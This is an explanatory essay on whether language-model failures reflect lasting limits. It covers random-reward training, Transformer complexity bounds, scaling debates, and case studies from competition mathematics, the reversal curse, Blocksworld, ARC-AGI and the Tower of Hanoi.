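In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random instead of for correct answers. Its score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards depended on correctness.

A random reward favours no attempt over another, so on average the updates should cancel out. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's cap on how much one update can reward a rise in a token's probability. With a cap of 20%, a token with a 1% probability reaches the limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% never reaches it because no probability can exceed 100%. The cap therefore restricts rare choices more than common ones, and training drifts towards what the model already tends to do. This model tended to reason by writing code, without running it. The share of answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90%, and those answers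 were presumably right more often.

The effect has clear limits. Shao and colleagues found that it often failed on other families of models, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, notes that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer exam, and that the cause is still in dispute:

- **The cap.** One later analysis found its bias too small to explain the gains.
- **Memorised problems.** Given the first 60% of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model to recalling stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems that it considers free of this overlap, but that doesn't rule out memorised test problems.
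- **A strong starting model.** Some models outside the Qwen family have improved too. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo 2 model went from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% with coin-toss rewards, even when each "question" was a string of random tokens. It did so only if the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning.

Whatever caused the gain from random rewards, they carry no information about which answers are right, so they can't have taught the model mathematics. On this model and test, only the remaining 7.7 points depended on the rewards being correct. Much of the gain from random rewards may not even require training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, found a meaningless prompt that raised the same model's score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that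 training claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat what ordinary prompting achieves without it.

### What "already there" can mean

Base models and untrained networks both give every possible text some probability, however small. An untrained network that chooses evenly among 100,000 tokens will write any particular 500-token proof with probability 10^−2500. If any nonzero probability counted as an existing ability, training could never create a new one. Yue and colleagues make a similar point, and therefore stress that their base models succeed within a realistic number of attempts.

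The question can be answered only for a specified number of attempts per problem. A workable definition is that a model has an ability at k attempts if it solves at least half of a given set of problems within k attempts each, under a stated prompt and a stated rule for success. Training *elicits* the ability at k attempts if the starting model already had it there, and *creates* it if only the trained model has it. In the ten-problem example, training created the ability at one attempt but only elicited it at ten, where the base model already solved 65%.

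The main claims then become compatible, or at least testable:

- **Yue and colleagues:** on standard problems in mathematics and programming, at budgets of 128 to 1,024 attempts, ordinary reward training elicits abilities, creates almost none and loses a few.
- **Wen and colleagues:** if success requires sound reasoning, reward training extends what a model can do on AIME at every budget up to 1,024.
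- **Yuan and colleagues:** on combinations that the base model almost never gets right, reward training creates abilities even at large budgets.
- **Cai and colleagues:** at a budget of 256, reward training creates abilities when a teacher supplies a few solutions first.
- **Shao and colleagues:** some large gains are elicitation by any standard, because rewards without information can produce them. A budget should therefore also count the prompts and light training that someone could try.

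The right number of attempts to allow when judging whether a model already has an ability depends on the purpose. For a user, it is the number of answers they can check. For reward training, it is the number of attempts the run makes at each problem. A model that learns a problem from its own successes must have solved it within that number, so by this standard direct learning always brings out an existing ability.

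Reward training can still create abilities indirectly, by carrying a skill from easier problems to harder ones. Suppose a base model gets each step of a problem right 10% of the time. It solves two-step problems once in a hundred attempts, often enough to learn from, but six-step problems only once in a million. If training on two-step problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve 53% of six-step problems on the first attempt, without having trained on any. The base model would have needed about 690,000 attempts at each problem for an even chance of solving it. This assumes that the skill carries over fully to longer chains. The drop from 30% with three functions to 15% with four in Yuan's experiment shows that errors still add up with length.

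## What makes a failure a lasting limit

A base model that solves one six-step problem in a million looks incapable of them, yet training on two-step problems might be enough to change that. Whether a failure lasts depends on its cause, and researchers can often find the cause by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. There are five main possibilities:

| Cause of the failure | What to change as a test | Would a larger model help? |
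|---|---|---|
| The test or prompt hid the ability | The scoring rule, the prompt or the number of attempts | There is no need for one |
| The model was too small | The model's size, in several steps | Yes |
| The data or training goal gave no reason to learn it | The data or the goal | Often not |
| The network's design can't compute the answer in the steps allowed | The number of steps, and the length of the problem | Only up to a point |
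| No system could do it | The information supplied, though a mathematical limit needs a proof | No |

It makes sense to check them in roughly this order, because rescoring a test costs almost nothing and training a larger model can be very expensive.

Addition is the standard example of a hidden ability. Scoring answers digit by digit, as Sanmi Koyejo described to Quanta Magazine, shows progress that exact-match scoring misses. Allowing the model more attempts is another good way to check for a hidden ability, but only where lucky guesses are unlikely.

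Researchers often test small models because they cost less. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* discusses research on whether AI models are ready to make scientific discoveries. The main experiments used a model with 109 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth of the size of the largest language models. The researchers also tested well-known large models, and any conclusion about large models has to be based on those results. In the Stanford lectures by Wei and Chung, Wei recommends plotting a curve instead of relying on a single score. For example, suppose a model fine-tuned on all the available examples scores 40%. If a model fine-tuned on half of them also scores 40%, collecting more examples probably won't help, but if it scores only 25%, collecting more probably will.

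The original training goal clearly gave the network no incentive to learn the path-finding task, since the same kind of network learned it in some settings once the goal changed. Imitation has a similar weakness, because a model trained only on a teacher's answers gets no reward for surpassing the teacher. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei concludes that imitation is necessary at first, but that surpassing the teacher requires reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.

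Some problems need more steps than the model gets. Willison (2023) quotes Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher, as saying that language models "just fail terribly" at simple graph-colouring puzzles unless their training data contained something similar. The aim is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match, and a solver who gets stuck has to undo earlier choices. A model that must answer immediately cannot do that. If the same model succeeds when it can write out its attempts, the shortage of steps caused the failure.

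Finally, the input may not contain the answer. In Wei's example, a sentence about Joe Biden's first wife has reached the word "a". The next word is "student", but it could as easily have been "woman", and no amount of training would reveal which one the writer chose. Other tasks are impossible even with full information. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. A model's failures can't show that a task is impossible. That takes an argument that applies to any system, such as a proof or a demonstration that the same input can have two different right answers.

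Only this last cause limits every system. A poor training goal or too few steps can make a model of any size fail, but the failure lasts only until developers change the goal or allow more steps.

### What a Transformer can compute in one pass

Suppose a model reads a list of shuffles of five cups in a row and has to give their final order. The order of the shuffles matters, because reversing the first two cups and then the last four gives a different result from reversing the last four first. Tracking a light through a long list of switch flips is much easier, because whether it is on depends only on the number of flips, which a Transformer can count in one pass.

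One pass through a Transformer with L layers can move information between positions at most L times. A longer list of shuffles gives the network more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers.

Earlier proofs, which *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on, show that this limits a single pass to a class of problems called TC⁰. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Tracking the cups lies outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ is smaller than another class called NC¹, as is widely conjectured.

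A chain of thought gets round this, because each token that the model writes becomes input for another pass. The model can write down the order of the cups after the first shuffle, then after the second, and so on, so that each pass only has to apply one shuffle. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a chain of a given length adds, for an input of n tokens:

| Length of the chain | If n is 1,000 | What the model can solve |
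|---|---|---|
| No chain | 0 tokens | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Slightly more at best; they found no specific problem that benefits |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups |
| Proportional to n² | About 1 million | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way connections |
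| Any fixed power of n | Varies | Exactly the problems in P, which ordinary computers can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

The table leaves out constant factors, so the token counts only illustrate how fast the chains grow. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that running a large model for as many steps as the last row requires is probably impractical.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked what a trained Transformer can do without its chain of thought. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth could reach. One of their tasks is equivalent to tracking the cups with 60 of the 120 possible rearrangements. Its ceiling is 1 in 60, the same as guessing, once the lists are long enough.

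Researchers trained small Transformers, mostly with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 shuffles. Models that wrote down the running order solved every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased that record before the final answer. Models trained without a chain of thought solved short lists but failed on longer ones, though those with more layers handled longer lists before failing. Among models trained with a chain of thought, only those that wrote one step per shuffle solved the task.

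Erasing the chain of thought also lowered open-weight reasoning models' scores on MATH-500 and AIME by between 52 and 82 percentage points. These models clearly rely on their chains, but the result doesn't prove that the problems require one. Nobody knows the ceiling for either benchmark, and the models had been trained to reason at length before answering, so they had little practice answering without a chain.

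### What the proofs leave open

A proof of this kind covers models that nobody has built yet, which no experiment can do. But it also depends on assumptions:

- The numbers inside the network have limited precision, with a number of digits that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length.
- TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which nobody has proved. The predicted ceiling for the cups depends on this too, since a fixed-depth circuit could track them if the two classes were the same.
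- The results about what a chain adds also assume an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard Transformer. The results about what remains out of reach don't need these changes.

The proofs concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't give the length at which a particular model will fail. A network can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. That takes 7 rounds for 128 shuffles and 20 for a million. If each round took five layers, a network with 100 layers could in principle track a million shuffles in one pass. Developers often add layers when they scale up a model, so scale could prevent this failure on any list that a user would supply, even though the network would still fail on some longer list.

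A task can also be easy on nearly all inputs even when solving it on every input is impossible. He and colleagues therefore distinguish tasks where fixed-depth circuits must fail on at least one input from tasks where they must fail on a substantial share of inputs. Only a result showing the second kind of failure predicts a noticeably low test score.

A proof that a Transformer can compute something doesn't mean training will find the right parameters. Gan and colleagues note that about 33 years passed between the 1989 theorem that neural networks can represent any continuous function and the release of ChatGPT. The path-finding failure is a smaller example of the same problem.

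### Does not work, or does not work yet

Most claims about what language models can't do rest on experiments, not proofs. Chung thinks that people draw the wrong conclusion from them. In a 2023 talk, which ChatTube's *Scaling and Advancements in Large Language Models (in 2023)* summarises, he argued that some abilities appear only at a certain scale, so researchers must keep unlearning ideas that newer models have invalidated. When something does not work, they should conclude only that it does not work yet. The argument has three steps:

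1. Researchers find failures by testing the models of the day.
2. Developers soon replace those models with more capable ones.
3. Conclusions about what models can't do therefore expire, and researchers should rerun their failed experiments on new models.

The first step is true of most reported failures, but some experiments also identify the cause, and those results should stay valid much longer than a score of zero alone. For example, Bachmann and Nagarajan traced the path-finding failure to a shortcut in the training goal, and that explanation should hold for larger models trained on the same task in the same way.

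The second step is hard to dispute, and it applies to successes as well as failures. Chung recalls in the Stanford lecture that in 2018, letting a model read text in both directions improved scores on a question-answering test by perhaps 20 points, but it made little difference when he later tried it in larger models. He had also tested about 60 modifications to the Transformer and found that hardly any mattered, but he says the conclusion might be different now.

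The third step goes too far if it means that every negative conclusion will expire. Wei sorted 202 tasks, mostly from BIG-Bench, by how accuracy changed as models grew:

| Change in accuracy with scale | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Improved smoothly | 29% |
| Stayed flat, then rose | 33% |
| Stayed flat throughout | 22% |
| No clear relationship | 13% |
| Got worse | 2% |

In total, performance on 55% of the tasks was flat at first. It rose sharply on three-fifths of those tasks before the largest model, which is a good reason to rerun a failed experiment, but it was still flat on the other two-fifths. When an audience member asked whether anything in the flat part of the curve had hinted at the later rise, Wei said he had noticed nothing. We therefore can't tell from a flat curve alone which group a task belongs to.

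Even a score that falls as models grow may recover at larger scale. Wei describes a prompt that asks a model to repeat "All that glisters is not glib". A very small model copies the sentence correctly. A somewhat larger one has learned the proverb and changes "glib" to "gold", while a still larger one can also follow the instruction and copies the sentence correctly. Testing only the first two would suggest that scale makes models worse at copying.

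### Objections to the argument

People remember the failures that larger models overcame, especially when a well-known critic had called them permanent, and tend to forget the ones that persisted. Wei's tally avoids some of this bias because it includes tasks on which performance stayed flat. Researchers also create the opposite bias when they stop using tests that models have solved, because the failures still under discussion are the ones that have survived so far. The fair way to measure how often failures disappear is to fix a list of them in advance and follow every item. Chung's advice to rerun experiments makes sense even if few failures disappear, because testing a new model is usually cheap.

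People also credit scale for gains that came from changes in method. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, so o3's success on a task that GPT-4o fails is not evidence that more pretraining would have been enough. Someone who predicted in 2023 that larger pretrained models would keep failing at that task might have been right about pretraining, even though language models can now do it.

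Chung can reply that his advice applies to whatever models come next, however their developers improve them. New methods also often depend on scale, since reward training needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. Both points are fair, but they defend a broader claim than the claim that scale alone removes failures. To separate the effects of scale and method, researchers would have to train models with the old method at today's scale and with the new method at the earlier scale. Patel and Han did something similar for data and model design, but only with tiny models.

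The most serious problem with saying that models can't do something "yet" is that the claim sets no deadline. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law, from a strong one, that new abilities will unexpectedly emerge as it does. An experiment could refute the weak version by finding that loss had stopped falling, but none could refute the strong version, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want supporters of the strong version to name the abilities before training larger models.

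In a later talk, from 2025, Chung said that AI still rarely generated new ideas, but that he expected this ability in future generations of models, "if not already there". By November 2026 OpenAI was describing groundbreaking mathematical results from one of its models, so he was right. But no result could have proved him wrong, because he could always have waited for another generation.

"Yet" doesn't need a deadline when it is advice about how long to trust an old experiment, because we can judge that advice by how often rerunning experiments changes the answer. It becomes a problem when people use it to predict that a particular failure will disappear.

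Critics of scaling often make vague predictions. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the news site Transformer quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, as saying that "just scaling LLMs" will not lead to human-level AI. The quotation includes no budget, date or definition of human level. It is also unclear whether a model with heavy reward training and long chains of thought would count as "just scaling".

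### Stating a limit that someone could refute

A testable claim has to name the kind of system, its resources, the task, the threshold for success and a date. The following invented claim about the cups does so. It predicts that no system will pass the threshold by the date:

| What to name | Example |
|---|---|
| Kind of system | A Transformer with at most 200 layers, trained by any method, that must answer without a chain of thought or other tools |
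| Resources | Any amount of training compute, but one attempt per question |
| Task | 1,000 new random lists of 10,000 shuffles, using the 60 rearrangements |
| Threshold | More than 10% correct, when guessing gets about 1.7% |
| Date | 31 December 2028 |

The kind of system matters because people disagree about which changes count as scaling. According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, Sutton believes that the key to true AI is agents that keep learning from experience after deployment. On his view, a larger model would not be enough if it stopped learning once training ended. A model that kept learning would be a different kind of system, so its success would not refute him.

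Resources include training compute, the number of attempts and the length of the chain of thought. The task needs a rule for choosing the questions, or critics and supporters could each pick the ones that suit them. Without a threshold, they could also treat any mistake as a failure or any correct answer as a success.

A mathematical proof doesn't need a date, but it may not give a testable prediction. The theorem about the cups holds for lists that are long enough but doesn't specify a length, so no single success could contradict it. The claim in the table is riskier. Combining 10,000 shuffles in pairs takes only 14 rounds, which a 200-layer network might have room for, so the claim depends on training not finding such a method. The claim excludes chains of thought, so a model that passed in 2027 would refute it only if it did so without writing down the order after each shuffle.

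## Failures once called limits, and what overcame them

Most published claims about what language models can't do are much vaguer than the made-up claim about the cups. In an early exception, researchers estimated how large a model would have to be to succeed at competition mathematics, and the answer was larger than anyone could ever build.

### Competition mathematics

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 and a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. They gave the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 eight solved problems in its prompt. Every model scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Six university students tried 20 of the problems by hand. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad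 got 18.

Size hardly helped. The largest GPT-2 had 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, but it scored 6.9% instead of 5.4%. If every further fifteenfold increase added another 1.5 points, reaching 40% would take 22 more of them:

1.5 × 10⁹ × 15²² ≈ 10³⁵ parameters

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the same figure and concluded that strong results would require new algorithms. A model of that size would have more than 10²² times as many parameters as Kimi K3.

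Writing out a solution before answering lowered the largest GPT-2's score to 5.3%. The researchers suspected that each mistake in the written solution led to more. A smaller GPT-2 given a complete solution except for the final answer got that answer right only about 40% of the time.

A year later, Google's Minerva scored about 50%. It had 540 billion parameters and extra training on mathematical text. For each problem, it wrote out many solutions and took the most common answer. The 2021 trend predicts about 10% for a model of that size, so the forecast was badly wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues were still right that progress would take more than size, since Minerva also relied on better data and written reasoning. Size probably mattered too, because writing out solutions had lowered the accuracy of the much smaller GPT-2.

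Reward training then improved models much further, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero on AIME, the competition that supplied some of MATH's hardest problems. GPT-5.5 scored 98.3% on the 2026 AIME. By the autumn of 2026, AI was solving open mathematical problems. OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions both proofs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that software can check every step.

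### Tasks on which larger models did worse

On some tasks, scores fell as models grew. McKenzie (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describes a public contest to find such tasks, which produced 11 datasets. He suggests four causes:

- The model repeats text it has memorised instead of following the prompt.
- It imitates undesirable patterns in its training data.
- The task contains an easier one, and the model does that instead.
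- The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains a task called hindsight neglect, in which the examples in the prompt are misleading. The model reads about a bet and has to say whether taking it was a good decision. Suppose a woman has a 90% chance of winning $50 and a 10% chance of losing $100. The bet is worth 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35 on average, so she was right to take it even if she loses. But in the prompt's examples, every good bet won and every bad bet lost. A model that is good at spotting patterns can learn to say yes whenever the person won, which fits all the examples but gives the wrong answer if the woman loses.

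By the time McKenzie's paper came out, Jason Wei and others had tried the tasks on larger models, including the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the eleven tasks, scores fell as models grew larger and then rose again, as in Wei's example of the altered proverb.

With one worked example in the prompt, scores on all eleven tasks either recovered or stayed level. When the models also wrote out their reasoning, many of the U-shaped curves became steady improvements. But researchers had to write the examples and reasoning steps by hand for each task, which is practical only when they already know what the model gets wrong.

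Larger models still do worse on some questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 of them in standard benchmarks, between 3.9% and 11.3% of each. On these questions, Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters scored 48% to 68%, and those with 70 billion or more scored 41% to 54%. Limiting the models to brief answers reversed the ranking, which suggests that writing too much had made the larger ones less accurate. The gap itself is weak evidence, though, because the questions were selected for larger models doing worse on them, and some will have qualified by chance.

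Reasoning models have a similar problem. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer. Larger models have overcome inverse scaling on many of the original tasks, but people can still build new tasks that produce it.

### Long multiplication

GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right when Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested it for *Faith and Fate* (2023). They also proved that, under certain assumptions, errors must get worse as the numbers get longer.

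Multiplying by an n-digit number the way schools teach it takes n smaller multiplications, one for each digit, followed by an addition. Suppose that a model always adds correctly but gets each smaller multiplication wrong with probability ε. Wrong partial results almost never add up to the right total, so if the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is about

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Errors build up here as they do under exact-match scoring, so the chance of a right answer approaches zero as n grows, however small ε is.

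The same proof would apply to a person working by hand. It assumes that the error rate ε stays fixed and that nobody checks the work. Lowering ε from 1% to 0.01% raises the success rate at 100 digits from 37% to 99%, so the proof is a poor guide to accuracy at the lengths people care about.

Later work showed that the failure on short numbers had little to do with model size. In 2024 Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, with about 0.1 billion parameters, to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps. They first trained it with the steps written out, then removed them a few at a time, so the network had to do more of the work internally. With ordinary training, the same model couldn't multiply numbers longer than four digits.

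The task is much easier for a model that can run code, because it can copy the two numbers into a one-line program. It could still copy a digit wrongly, but it no longer has to do the arithmetic. Without tools, any given model is still likely to fail nearly every time once the numbers are long enough.

### Facts learned in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model that had learned such a fact with the name first gave that name no more probability than a random one when prompted with the description.

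This is unsurprising because the model is trained to predict the next token. The name comes before the film, so training on the sentence raises the probability of the film after the name but doesn't train the model to predict the name from the film.

More text doesn't necessarily fix the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that it remains even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the tendency for a few words to be very common and most to be rare. Web pages mention a famous director and her films in both orders many times, but they may mention an obscure director and her films only once. A larger collection of text also includes more obscure people.

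One solution is to train on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names intact so that "Daphne Barrington" doesn't become "Barrington Daphne". Models trained this way did far better on reversed facts than conventionally trained models with the same total compute, and better on standard tests than those with the same data.

Changing the training goal can also overcome a failure. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in text. On a reversed-fact task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method then raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

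The reversal curse is the clearest case of a failure that researchers know how to fix but that scale doesn't remove. Ordinary training still doesn't reward a larger model for storing a fact in both directions. Users may seldom notice, because models can easily reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, and a model with a search tool can look it up.

### Stacking blocks

In Blocksworld, a classic planning problem, a robot arm must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time, and it can't pick up a block that has another on top. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-3 and BLOOM, an open model, on problems with at most five blocks, most of which take no more than eight steps. All the models did poorly, including a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In an early trial, 70% of people found the shortest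 plan. GPT-4 also failed most of the group's tests in *PlanBench* (2022), which describes language models as "pretty ineffective" at this kind of reasoning "as of right now".

By 2024 the best ordinary model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, solved 62.6% of the problems, according to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). In the same paper, ordinary models scored below 5% on "Mystery Blocksworld", which keeps the rules but changes the words, so that the arm might "attack" a block instead of picking it up. The change wouldn't affect a planner that relied only on the rules. Like GPT-4's results on the cipher, the low scores suggest that the models depended heavily on familiar text.

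An early version of o1 solved 97.8% of the problems in ordinary wording, but about 41% of the disguised ones when given a worked example, and 37% when random strings replaced the words. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 disguised problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1 took more than a minute per problem.

The jump to 97.8% almost certainly came from reward training and long reasoning, because o1 and GPT-4o had the same pretraining loss. The failure on disguised problems was harder to overcome. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many planning problems as LAMA, another conventional planner, across several kinds of task. Disguising the wording still lowered GPT-5's score, though less than it had for earlier models. A model that can run a planner doesn't need to solve such problems itself.

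### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can solve problems unlike any it has seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the one rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

Larger models made almost no progress on the ARC-AGI puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Then a preview version of o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much compute per puzzle. The higher score cost about $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person.

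ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, concluded that no amount of extra compute could have got these results from GPT-4. o3's base model was hardly better than GPT-4o's at predicting text, which supports this conclusion. Data may have contributed, since OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that base models still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles in March 2026. The claim that pretraining alone would not solve them has held up so far, although language models with reward training and a chain of thought did solve them.

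ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required more steps of reasoning. People took about five minutes per puzzle. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24%. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. Contest entries have to run offline on modest hardware, so the teams could not use the largest models.

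One strong entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how it works: several copies of an open-weight model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another step inspects and revises their answers. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component. A much smaller model, with only 76 million parameters and trained from scratch, scored 35.69%.

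Practice on similar puzzles may explain part of the progress. The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained leading models on huge numbers of ARC-like puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours, but in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. A model with that much practice needs less of the adaptability the test was designed to measure.

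ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses small games on a 64 × 64 grid, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people playing for the first time, so winning by trying everything earns little. People can solve every game. These are some of the models' scores on games that are not public:

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves the model's reasoning |
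|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The two set-ups differ in the software around the model, called a harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model in the standard harness carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that, with these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

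In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues use a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to its parameters. People can study the public games while they design a harness, so results on the non-public games are better evidence. On those games, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

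Some of the original failure therefore came from the test, which didn't let models see their earlier reasoning. But newer models also raised the score in the standard harness from 0.51% to 81.2% between March and December. The contributions of pretraining and reward training to that gain are hard to separate because developers improved both.

### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 32,767 for fifteen. The models had to list every move, and their accuracy collapsed at seven or eight disks. On puzzles too hard for them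 to solve, they also wrote less reasoning instead of more. The researchers took this as evidence of a deeper limit on reasoning.

Critics replied that the test measured the ability to write long lists. In *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers asked several of the models for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks. The models wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The Apple team answered that lack of space could not explain the failures, because the first wrong move came early, at around move 40 with eight disks.

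Both sides have a point, because writing the program and listing the moves require different abilities. Writing the program shows that the models could produce the method, though they may have memorized the code, since Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Listing the moves tests whether a model can follow a method for hundreds of steps without a mistake. If the first mistake typically comes at around move 40, the error rate is roughly 2.5% per move, and at that rate a model would solve the eight-disk puzzle about once in 600 attempts. To succeed half the time, it would need an error rate below 0.3%. A small, constant error rate could explain the collapse in scores, but not why the models used less reasoning on the hardest puzzles.

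In another puzzle, River Crossing, the player has to get pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Some of the versions given to the models had no solution, because they had six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. When *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) retested the models on solvable versions, they handled more than 100 pairs. They still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work through it in stages.

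In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, to solve the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. Each call had to produce only one move, following a strategy in the prompt, and software chose among several answers by vote. This tested whether the model could execute a strategy, not whether it could discover one, but the earlier models had failed at execution.

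### What removed each failure

| Case | Original claim | What removed the failure | Latest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Reaching 40% would take about 10³⁵ parameters | Mathematical text, written reasoning and reward training, with larger models | Overcome: 98.3% on AIME 2026, and proofs of open problems |
| Inverse scaling | Larger models do worse | Size alone on six of eleven tasks; examples and written reasoning helped on the others | Partly overcome: larger models still do worse on some questions |
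| Long multiplication | Errors build up with length | Training on written steps, or running code | Overcome with code; very long numbers remain hard without it |
| Reversed facts | Learning "A is B" doesn't teach "B is A" | Training on reversed text, or a different training goal | Partly overcome: ordinary next-token training doesn't fix it |
| Blocksworld | Language models can't plan | Reward training and long reasoning | Overcome in ordinary wording, partly overcome in disguised wording |
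| ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | Larger pretrained models won't solve them | Reward training, long reasoning, programs and probably practice on similar puzzles | Overcome: 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Models lack the ability to explore and learn unfamiliar games | Newer models, and a harness that preserves their reasoning | 100% with that harness, 81.2% with the standard one |
| The Illusion of Thinking | Reasoning collapses on larger puzzles | A corrected test for River Crossing; programs or voting for the Tower of Hanoi | Overcome with these methods |

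Size alone removed the failure in one of the eight cases, and only on six of that case's eleven tasks. Six cases needed a new method, if we count the last one by its Tower of Hanoi result. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't fit either group, because nobody has separated the effects of larger models, better training and the harness. This count understates the role of size, since some of the methods work only once a model is good enough to use them.

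These eight cases are famous because people called them limits, and some were designed to resist scaling, so they are not a random sample. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Failures that larger models quickly overcame, such as GPT-3's early trouble with three-digit addition, seldom became famous enough to appear in such a list. Performance on a third of the 202 tasks that Wei sorted stayed flat and then improved as models grew, so size alone probably removes more failures than these eight cases suggest.

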